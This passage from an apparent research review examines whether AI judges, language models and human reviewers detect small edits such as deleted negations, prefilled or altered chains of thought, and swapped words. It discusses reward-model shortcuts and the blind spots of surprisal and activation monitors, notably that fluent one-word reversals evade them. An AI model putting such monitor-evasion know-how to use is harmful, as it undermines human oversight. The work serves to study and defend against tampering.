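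In a second experiment, the researchers kept the answer the same and had Mistral reverse the criterion. They used 1,000 conversations, with answers from a Gemma model and a Llama model. The verdict flipped as expected in 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the Llama cases. The judge failed the answer under both the original and the reversed criterion in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. Some of these double failures may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose, for example, fails both "states the correct dose" and "states a wrong dose".

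The judge may also have relied on the wording of the criterion. A classifier given only the criteria, without the answers, predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88%. This is partly expected, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. But words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that led to a fail verdict. If "not" in a criterion makes the judge more likely to fail an answer, adding it to reverse the criterion would produce these double failures. Bagaria and colleagues didn't test this.

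A model may also reach the right judgment but state the wrong verdict. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* compares models' stated verdicts with judgments read from their internal activity. When the question was negated or the meaning of the response options was reversed, AUC fell by 0.127 for the stated verdicts but by only 0.024 for the internal judgments. Developers could therefore try asking whether an answer does something rather than whether it fails to do it.

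*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) varies the question, while *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* varies the rule and reports more encouraging results. Its five judges decided whether an AI agent's actions were safe, once under a strict policy and once under a lenient one. The judges changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, and only one of the 516 changes went in the wrong direction. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, changed 59%. A perfect judge wouldn't change every verdict, because a serious violation breaks both policies. Some judges also changed verdicts when the policy's meaning stayed the same. For three of the smaller judges, moving an exception clause to the front of the policy flipped 6.4 to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that flipped when the researchers reran the same prompt, while GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips.

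### RAND's tests of stronger judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing program from the research organisation RAND. In its "label flip" test, a model rewrites an answer so that it clearly violates the rubric or deserves the opposite label, but keeps the topic and overall structure. Other tests paraphrase the answer without changing its meaning, or change only its layout by adding blank lines, spaces or indentation.

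The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table gives the average share of correct verdicts:

| Change to the answer | Should the verdict change? | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | No | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three tests) | No | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | No | 71.7% | 57.5% |
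| Label flip | Yes | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues describe the judges as robust on these benchmarks and conclude that formatting disrupts them more than changes of meaning do. The HarmBench figures fit that conclusion, but on FORTRESS the label flips caused the most errors. The paraphrase results don't support the conclusion, because paraphrases keep the meaning and test only whether the verdict stays the same. Some of the errors attributed to formatting might also have occurred without it, since the judges gave the expected verdict on only 68.2% of unaltered HarmBench copies.

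Each test used only about ten texts, so a judge that gets five out of ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 24 to 76%. Individual judges scored between 30 and 70% on the FORTRESS label flips, but chance could largely explain that spread.

The judges did better on longer transcripts of AI agents at work. A model altered 16 transcripts to make the agent break a rule, and a person then revised 14 of them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations (87.5%), while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 (68.75%), a gap of only three transcripts. Of 16 other transcripts edited to comply with the rules, Gemini wrongly flagged four and the other judges one each. The alterations could extend over several messages, so these hit rates don't apply to a single changed word.

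### Tests that declare the expected direction

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a correct one, as the 88 backwards pairs in Bagaria and colleagues' experiment show. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labeling every edit "invariant" if the verdict should stay the same or "directional" if it should get worse. A separate model checks that each edit matches its label. The seven directional edits include inserting a factual inconsistency and removing content that the task requires.

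This test included two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On school maths problems, their verdicts on the original answers were 96 to 98% accurate, and harmless edits changed less than 1% of those verdicts, but they detected only 41 to 68% of the damaging edits. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, was about 90% accurate on the originals but detected only about 10% of the damaging edits. On general conversations, which the judges scored from 1 to 10, the two larger models lowered their scores for 63 to 69% of the damaged items.

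So a judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will notice an alteration. The detection rates need careful interpretation, because an answer with a broken format or an unsupported remark can still contain correct maths, and a judge could reasonably pass it. Using a different model to write the edits also changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average, but changed the flip rate for harmless edits by only 0.5 points. Hassell and colleagues pool the different kinds of damage in their main results, so there is no separate rate for factual inconsistencies.

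*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests AI judges without human labels by damaging a good answer and asking a judge to choose between the two versions. One edit changes numbers at random, which could turn a safe dose into a dangerous one. The others cut off the ending, shuffle sentences, delete names or repeat sentences. Excluding ties, the judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the original in 81.5% of English comparisons and 66.0% of Swahili ones.

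Those figures also combine all five edits, so they don't show how often the judge detected a changed number. They come from only ten original answers per language. And when KC swapped the order of the two versions, the judge gave the same verdict for only 63% of the English items and 48% of the Swahili ones.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the variation probably comes from whether the judge can see the source documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on the same claims with and without those documents. Without them, the judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5 to 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With them, it was 77.5 to 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge with the documents did better than any judge without them.

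One example shows why a better model can't always make up for a missing source. A user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and one of the passages the assistant found gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The assistant replied that the passages didn't contain enough information. The reply looked careful, and a judge that saw only the reply passed it all three times. The judge flagged it once it could read the passages.

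A short excerpt of the source can be enough to help the judge. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the hit rate. A reference answer was a less reliable substitute for the source. For news summaries, a judge with a correct reference summary but no article had a balanced accuracy of 55.2%, slightly worse than with neither. An article can have many correct summaries, so a difference from one of them is weak evidence of an error.

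The verdict also depends on the judge's scoring criteria. A rubric for the ibuprofen answer might give points for explaining the risk of bleeding and for suggesting a pharmacist. Deleting "not" from the warning affects neither item, so a judge that follows the rubric exactly would give the reversed answer full marks. The medical errors that Farrow and colleagues planted often left rubric scores unchanged. In a separate test on pairs of correct and wrong answers, they removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest errors, the AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

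Negation may be among the easier changes for a judge to notice when a criterion covers it. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma in which HealthBench scores changed substantially when sentences were negated and much less when irrelevant text was added. This is consistent with SummEdits, in which GPT-4 had the source document and was best at detecting inserted negations.

Stronger models also do better, but they still miss some changes. In the MAWILE tests, the more accurate judges noticed more of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts were more consistent than those of smaller judges when only the layout of a policy changed. The GPT-5.6 models are the newest judges in these experiments, and more capable ones have since appeared. No published test seems to have given a leading late-2026 judge a large set of human-confirmed one-word reversals, along with the source and a criterion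 that covers the altered point. Its detection rate in such a test could well be much higher than most of the figures above.

### Training judges on minimal pairs

Developers can also try to train a judge to notice small changes. Many judges of this kind are reward models, which give each answer a score and learn from pairs in which one answer is better. The usual training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

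where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the better and worse answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Training pushes r⁺ above r⁻ using whatever distinguishes the two answers.

Suppose a simple reward model takes two features as input: whether the advice is correct (1 or 0) and how many words the answer has. With a correct answer of 200 words and a wrong one of 150, the features are (1, 200) and (0, 150), and their difference is (1, 50). The model can rank this pair correctly by rewarding length alone. If the two answers are a minimal pair of the same length, the difference is (1, 0). Length cancels out, so the model can lower the loss only by rewarding correctness. The same applies to tone, layout and vocabulary.

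Ordinary training and test data often allow such shortcuts. RewardBench is a popular test of reward models, and its designers tried to remove the advantage of longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of its pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model in the usual way and tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface style is a misleading guide to quality. The model chose the better answer only 41.3% of the time, worse than guessing.

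Liu and colleagues improved this to 50.0% by giving less weight to training pairs whose ranking depended on surface style. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. However, their method only trains models to keep their verdicts steady under edits meant to preserve an answer's content, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models became better or worse at noticing reversals.

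*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training a reward model to respond to differences in substance and ignore differences in style. Some training pairs contain answers that differ mainly in one quality that matters, such as factual accuracy. Other pairs match two answers with a question that neither addresses and are labeled ties, which trains the model not to reward bullet points or a confident tone by themselves.

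The clearest results for minimal pairs come from image captions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, changed one detail in a caption, such as turning a red fence blue, and trained a small scoring layer to prefer the original. With the same number of pairs, this layer did 3 to 5 percentage points better than one trained on a curated set of preference pairs. When the wrong caption came from a different image, the layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model, because it had learned to rely on length and style. Another version, which learned to prefer human-written captions to model-written ones, scored 36% on the benchmark, below chance.

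Minimal pairs remove these shortcuts, but the judge still learns mainly from the kinds of edit in its training data. Li and colleagues trained two scoring layers on different halves of their edited captions. The two layers did about equally well on the benchmark, but their scores for judging hallucinations differed by 6.4 points. The single-word edits in these experiments changed colours, numbers, sizes and positions, so a judge trained on them would have had no examples of a missing "not".

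## Do language models notice when their own words have been changed?

A developer can also ask the model that wrote a text whether someone has altered it. Unlike a separate AI judge, the writing model might recognise its own wording, and it can calculate how probable each word was given the request. But in published tests, models have usually missed such changes unless the inserted text was obviously out of place. Most of these tests used odd nouns, changed digits or whole inserted sentences, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model would notice a missing "not".

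### Ways to change a model's text

A language model writes one token at a time. The program that runs it adds each new token to the text and feeds the whole text back in to get the next one. Nothing in that text marks which tokens the model chose. If the program replaces a token before feeding the text back, the model continues from the replacement as if it were its own.

Developers can write the opening of an answer and have the model continue it, which they call prefilling. A chat application usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the application or a relay service can edit an earlier answer. Someone can also edit a finished answer and paste it into a new message, where the model reads it as the user's text. Tests with edited histories or pasted text most closely resemble injected edits.

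### One odd word

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested replacement during writing. He had 19 open models answer 100 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf". Cetoli used the names of 100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", a term for a shared false memory, which made 10,100 trials per model. Three language models then labelled each reply by majority vote, and a reply could receive several labels:

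| Label | Lowest and highest share among the models |
|---|---|
| The reply became incoherent or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| The reply still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| The reply remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| The reply mentioned a substitution | 0–1.3% |

Across all models, fewer than one reply in a thousand mentioned a substitution. Replies that remarked on the odd word usually gave it an innocent explanation. Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Another model apologised for having written "rowboat", and a third blamed a typo in the user's question.

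Size didn't predict how often a model remarked on the word. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it in 46% of replies and Phi-4, which is the same size, in 1%. "Mandela effect" was a strong hint that something was wrong, but it raised the overall rate only from 16% to 22%.

The test may underestimate what models can do. Cetoli never asked them whether anything was wrong, and his sample included no leading commercial models. The program also kept replacing "the" in any comments a model made about the problem, although it left most quoted uses of the word alone.

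### Surprisal as a warning signal

The models' probabilities changed even when their replies didn't mention the odd word. Cetoli measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token:

s_t = −ln p(x_t | x_{<t}),

where x_t is the token at position t and x_{<t} is everything before it. As *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains, a certain event has a surprisal of 0 and a very improbable one has a high surprisal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.91.

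For each swap, Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the next eight tokens and compared it with the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after the swap in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, which means the tokens were typically about 6% to 42% less probable.

The two models with the largest rises seldom commented on the odd word. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the word in only 13% of replies, while Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest (0.40) and did so in 3%. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, but its rise was only 0.18. A developer who wants to detect tampering should therefore not rely on the model to mention it, but can instead run the finished text through the model with the original request and record the probability of every token.

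However, Cetoli's results don't show that such a monitor would work. He reports averages over thousands of trials, with no cutoff, hit rate or false-alarm rate for single replies. He also left out the swapped word, because the model hadn't chosen it. Almost any text is harder to continue after a nonsensical word, so the rise in the following tokens needn't mean that a model recognised anything.

### Why a reversal may raise surprisal much less

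A fluent reversal gives this kind of monitor far less to work with. Suppose a model has written "The patient should" and gives these probabilities, invented for illustration, to the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| take | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| canoe | 0.00001 | 11.51 |

If someone deletes "not" from "The patient should not take ibuprofen with this medicine", "take" now follows "should", with a surprisal of 1.90 nats. A cutoff of 5 nats would flag an out-of-place word such as "canoe" but miss this reversal. A cutoff just below 1.90 would catch the reversal, but it would also flag every other word with a probability under about 15%, such as "tablet" where "drug" or "medicine" would fit as well. If one word in twenty were that improbable, an unaltered 200-word reply would produce ten false alarms.

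The words after the edit may not help detect it either, since "ibuprofen with this medicine" follows naturally from both "should take" and "should not take". Surprisal would probably rise after the edit only if the reply later contradicted the altered advice.

The method could work better where the model is almost certain. If the model gave "not" a probability of 0.999, "take" could have a probability of at most 0.001, so the surprisal of "take" would be at least 6.91. Surprisal might therefore expose the reversal of a well-known safety warning but miss a reversal in advice where either answer would be reasonable.

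Developers could also monitor a model's internal activity. Yoon and colleagues found that negation produces a pattern in Gemma 3 12B's activity. Removing it at the last token of a negated question undid much of the negation's effect on later processing. A monitor might use this pattern to detect when a model is processing a "not", but it would still need a way to check whether the text should contain one.

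In the only direct test on small medical errors, Kwok and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to detect word-level errors in answers written by GPT-4o. It reached a macro F1 of only 36.8%, worse than guessing. GPT-4o's internal activity isn't public, so the classifier must have used a different model's. A classifier trained on the internal activity of the model that wrote the answers might do better.

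### Changes to the chain of thought

Many current models write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four large open models directly whether someone had changed theirs. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and the questions came from three sets of difficult exam and competition problems. The researchers used six kinds of change:

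- inserting one irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the reasoning
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all of the supplied reasoning
- replacing the reasoning with another model's work on the same problem

To test detection, Napa and colleagues altered half of the reasoning chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They warned the models that someone might have made changes. Accuracy was usually only a little better than guessing, and often the difference wasn't statistically significant. On two of the three question sets, most results weren't significantly better than guessing even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. In early trials without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

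On MMLU-Pro, one of the question sets, none of the four models was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's. They seem to have looked for odd reasoning in general, which weakens the main argument for asking the model that wrote the reasoning, instead of a separate judge, to detect changes.

In another experiment, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen) of cases. Accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. The missed deletions are more worrying than the missed paraphrases, because a deletion leaves no odd words behind, while a paraphrase is harmless if it keeps the meaning.

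The irrelevant step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which stands out in a chemistry or geometry problem. Napa and colleagues also tried inserting a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. Every model then did worse than chance at detecting whether a chain had been changed. This is their most relevant experiment for fluent edits, although the inserted text was a whole sentence and didn't necessarily reverse the meaning.

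When models did find subtler changes, they used clues that any reader could see. Kimi noticed that a chain went straight from option G to option I and inferred that the discussion of H was missing. In another case, Qwen noticed that the reasoning supported one option but the conclusion named another. Such a mismatch could also expose a reversed answer if the chain is intact and doesn't contain the same mistake.

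### One changed digit

A model can also accept a wrong result without checking it against the correct work that precedes it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply two large numbers. They changed one digit of the product in its reasoning, then gave the reasoning back with the question as its "previous thought". The model worked through the multiplication again, and its last step was to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the altered product, 159,973,389,714,262.

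The researchers scored each model from 0.5 (always resisted the altered digits) to 1 (always adopted them). On six word problems with one changed digit each, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. Warnings didn't reliably help. When the prompt said that the model's earlier thinking was wrong and that it should start again, DeepSeek-R1's score fell only to 0.83, and Kimi k1.5 and Doubao stayed at 1.00.

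Models were generally better at resisting edits that changed more digits. Cui and colleagues think the size of the numerical error matters most, so an edit that looks small may be the hardest to catch. They also found that models often reasoned for much less time, in some cases over 60% less, when given a finished solution. Quick checks of results that look complete are the most likely to miss a reversal.

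Six word problems and a handful of sums are too few for precise estimates, and all five models date from early 2025 or before. DeepSeek-R1 had written all the altered reasoning, so the other four models weren't checking their own words, although the prompt presented the reasoning as theirs.

### Recovery from altered reasoning

Models do much better when the change comes in the middle of their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning on maths, science and logic problems. They used seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times, and the researchers counted it as recovered if at least five answers were correct.

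Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases, but weaker for the smallest model and for changes early in the reasoning. The two models that did best on this measure stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

Expressions of doubt seem to be part of how models notice changes. In ordinary reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before, and the share rose sharply just after most kinds of change. After one invented fact about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

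Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the reasoning so far, it removed many of the doubts, and only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent drop in correct answers, even though the rewrites were meant to keep the content. An edit that makes a text sound more confident may therefore make the model less likely to question it.

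These results are less reassuring about reversals than they look. The tests used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model could recover by working out the answer again, without recognising that anyone had interfered. A model that summarises a patient's record can't work out from general knowledge whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics. If someone edits a finished answer, the model has no remaining steps in which to find the error unless a user asks it to check.

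### The same error in a user's message

If a user asks a model about altered text, its answer may depend on whose words it thinks they are. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors in either a model's own answer or the user's message. The model ended its reply without correcting the error when its own answer to 1 + 1 was "3", but corrected the same answer when it was in the user's message.

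Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's answer) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message and 28% when the error is in the model's own answer, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models that don't write a long chain of thought was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

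Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so without the prompt. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. This agrees with Napa and colleagues, who found that reasoning models did about equally well on their own and other models' text.

A user can work around the problem by pasting the answer into a new message and asking the model to check it as someone else's work. The benefit may be modest for errors that the model made itself. In Tsui's tests, models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of their own natural errors when those errors appeared in a user's message. The models were also not told to look for mistakes in their own answers, and explicitly asking them to might reduce the gap.

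### Detection by frontier models

Most of these experiments use open models because developers of leading commercial models often don't let outsiders edit their chains of thought. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested some commercial models by other means. The researchers chose harmless questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation. The inserted text reversed the model's position, but it took whole sentences to do so.

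When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were. It never flagged an unaltered text. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, so detection depends heavily on how the question is worded. Its more capable successors may do better.

Claude Opus 4.5 also often went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, in 28% of cases when the insertion was in an earlier turn and 25% when it was in the reasoning. A user might then see the model change its advice without learning that someone had altered the earlier message. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, the opposite was more common, with the model identifying the insertion but going along with it in 28% of cases.

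A model may also disown text for reasons unrelated to tampering. On transcripts of programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successes than failures as its own. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident.

Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model identified text as not its own, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. Deleting one "not" leaves the style almost unchanged, so a model would be more likely to contradict the altered advice than to report the change, and only if it already held a firm view on the question.

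## How often do human reviewers notice?

The last check on an AI output is often a person who reads it before acting on it or passing it on. In published tests, people noticed between 9% and about 95% of the errors or swaps researchers showed them. Rates were highest among radiologists who knew they were looking for errors in reports from their own field, and lowest among people who had no reason to expect a change. Most of these tests altered names, diagnoses or sides of the body, so they are only indirect evidence of how often people notice a missing "not". Schuster and colleagues tested negations more directly in an experiment with news articles, where participants caught 59% of the altered articles with the negations highlighted for them.

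### Why readers miss a wrong word

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing the wrong name, even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) gives a more extreme example, in which nearly 90% of people answered yes to "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", although a man who has a widow is dead.

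Readers may miss small edits because comprehension is often only "good enough", as Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue. On their view, readers work out as much of the meaning as they need and leave the rest vague. The traditional view is that readers look up the meaning of every word and combine them, more or less automatically, into a complete meaning for the sentence, in which case they shouldn't miss the edits. One piece of evidence for the "good enough" view is that people will discuss where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. Another is that readers of "Mary and John saved $100" don't seem to settle whether the two saved $100 each or $100 between them until a later sentence makes it matter.

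Readers are probably more likely to miss a wrong word if it fits the topic. Many people don't notice the error in "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, and the same question about Napoleon would fool few people. A reversed instruction also fits its topic. If "The patient should not take ibuprofen with this medicine" loses its "not", it still mentions the right drug and the right patient, and a doctor might well write it. The reader may also know nothing that contradicts it, whereas almost everyone who falls for the Moses question knows about Noah.

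Bohan also recorded readers' eye movements. When readers caught a wrong word, their reading was badly disrupted after a slight delay. When they missed it, their eye movements and brain activity showed only weak signs that they had registered anything, and Bohan cautions that these signs need replication. So a reviewer can't treat reading a page smoothly as evidence that the page is right.

Wording also affects what readers notice, because it directs their attention. Brédart and Modolo found in 1988 that people spot the error far more often when the sentence about the Ark begins "It was Moses who", which presents the name as the main point.

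Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, showed people a short text twice, sometimes with one word replaced the second time. People missed a replacement with a similar meaning more often when the word was out of focus. Sturt and colleagues concluded that readers don't always take in a word's full meaning, and that focus affects how much of it they take in.

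This design is closer to an injected edit than the Moses question is, because a correct version exists and the reader has just seen it. It also suggests that a reversal would be hardest to notice when the changed word is outside the sentence's focus. "What the patient must not take is ibuprofen" puts the focus on the drug, so a reader might notice a change of drug but miss the loss of "not". This is a guess, since these experiments mostly changed nouns.

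It is also unclear how often reviewers notice when a word is replaced by its antonym. "Increase" and "decrease" both describe a change and differ only in direction, so a reader who remembers only that the dose changes could accept either.

Researchers sometimes assume that experts will notice such edits. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) changed "calcifications" to "metal calcifications" in a brain scan report. They say any radiologist would immediately recognise this as impossible, but they tested only the two models, not radiologists. The word "metal" comes at the start of a routine list of findings, where a reader who expects nothing unusual could easily miss it.

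### Doctors who answer patients with AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested people in a realistic job. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area to deal with 18 messages from patients in a simulation. An AI had drafted a reply to each message, and the physicians could edit the draft before "sending" it. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

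- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of them. Each error got past at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

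Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the draft. The physician may have reworded the greeting or softened the tone, which takes much less attention to the medical content than checking it does.

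None of the four errors was a one-word reversal. The typo is the most similar in form, because it is one small slip in a reply that may otherwise be sound, and at most seven physicians corrected it. The reply about stomach viruses has the effect most like a reversal's, since it reassures a parent whose child needs emergency care. Five physicians caught that error, but it is mainly an omission, which a physician can notice only after thinking of the diagnosis.

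The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among such physicians could be anywhere from about 41 to 85%. The study included no physicians who wrote their replies without a draft, so some of the 15 who missed the child's ketoacidosis might have missed it on their own.

### Proofreading medical reports and notes

Radiologists do much better when finding errors is the whole task. Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, inserted 150 errors into 100 reports and mixed these with 100 others. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and swaps of left and right. Six radiologists and GPT-4 then looked for them:

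| Reader | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Best senior radiologist | 94.7% |
| Senior radiologists, average | 89.3% |
| Attending physicians, average | 80.0% |
| Residents, average | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% |

These rates are probably higher than in daily work. Half the reports contained an error, and the readers knew what they were looking for. Gertz and colleagues also thought the readers might have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were observing them (Hall, 2024, *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?*).

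Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used errors that radiologists had made in ordinary work at a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior colleagues had reviewed them as usual, but 4,431 of 95,582 reports (4.6%) still contained an error that a reader could find from the text alone. These included contradictions such as a "clear fracture line" in the description and "no definite fracture" in the conclusion.

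Three radiologists then searched 300 of the faulty reports, which contained 335 errors. The most experienced, with ten years of practice, found and correctly classified 67% of the errors. The second managed 53%, and the least experienced, with three years, 45%. The model Qwen3 reached 96%. This measure is stricter than the share of errors spotted, because a radiologist who noticed a contradiction but labelled it an omission got no credit, so the results don't show that these radiologists were worse than the ones in the 2024 experiment.

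The two senior radiologists who labelled the whole collection give a better indication of what experts can do. They had 18 and 21 years of experience, worked independently, and then settled their disagreements. The published agreement figures imply that both marked about 3,800 reports as faulty before any discussion. If they kept all of those, only one of the two had initially marked the remaining 630 or so of the 4,431 faulty reports. That means about one faulty report in seven got past one or the other of them, even though their only job was to find errors. Any errors that both missed would add to that.

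Clinical notes are harder because the reader must often judge the medicine as well as the wording. In Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues' *MEDEC* (2024), about half the test notes contain one wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or cause of infection. Two doctors reviewed 569 of the notes and were right about whether a note contained an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. They caught 83% and 72% of the wrong diagnoses.

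OpenAI's o1-preview caught 93 to 100% of the errors of each type, more than the doctors did, but it was less accurate overall, at 67.5%. To score that low, it must have wrongly flagged about six in ten of the correct notes.

Some of the notes in *MEDEC* came from real hospital records, into which medical students had planted errors. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so the text contained internal clues of the kind a one-word reversal sometimes leaves. One doctor scored 76% at judging whether a note contained an error, but only 42% when also required to identify the wrong sentence in notes that had one. In about a third of the notes, then, the doctor knew that something was wrong but blamed the wrong sentence. A reviewer who "corrects" the wrong sentence can leave the original error in place and add another. The second doctor scored 77% and 71% on the same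 two tasks.

### Left/right swaps and missing negations

Radiologists are relatively good at catching swaps of left and right. Hall reports that in the 2024 experiment, senior radiologists caught 91% of them, residents 89%, and GPT-4 78%. Residents caught only 80% of errors of all types. A likely reason is that a report often names the side more than once, so one swapped word contradicts another sentence.

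If every mention of the side is wrong, a reviewer can't detect the error without the image. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a tool called ATARI that checks reports for wrong-side errors. It was 97.4% accurate when it used only the text and 98.3% when it could also query the image. The gain may be small because few of the errors in that sample were repeated throughout the report.

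Data on missing negations are much scarcer. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, define a negation error as a negative phrase that is missing or misused so that the meaning is completely reversed. Two radiologists checked the models' detections, 50 for each type of error. The last two columns below follow from the published totals:

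| Type of error the model reported | Both radiologists confirmed it | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Left/right | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| Change to other key details | 15 | 31 | 4 |
| Transcription | 42 | 6 | 2 |

The radiologists saw only what a model had flagged, so these figures don't measure how often humans notice errors on their own. Many of the detections that neither radiologist confirmed were probably false alarms. The 19 negation cases in the middle column are more interesting because the radiologists disagreed even after the model had flagged a possible reversal. They disagreed on only eight left/right errors.

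Some of the 19 reports may have been ambiguous. "No definite change" and "no change" are close enough that two experts could disagree about whether a word is missing. In other cases, one radiologist may have overlooked a real reversal, or the other may have accepted a false alarm. The published totals don't show how often each of these happened, but they suggest that a highlighted negation still needs more careful reading than a highlighted "left".

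### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

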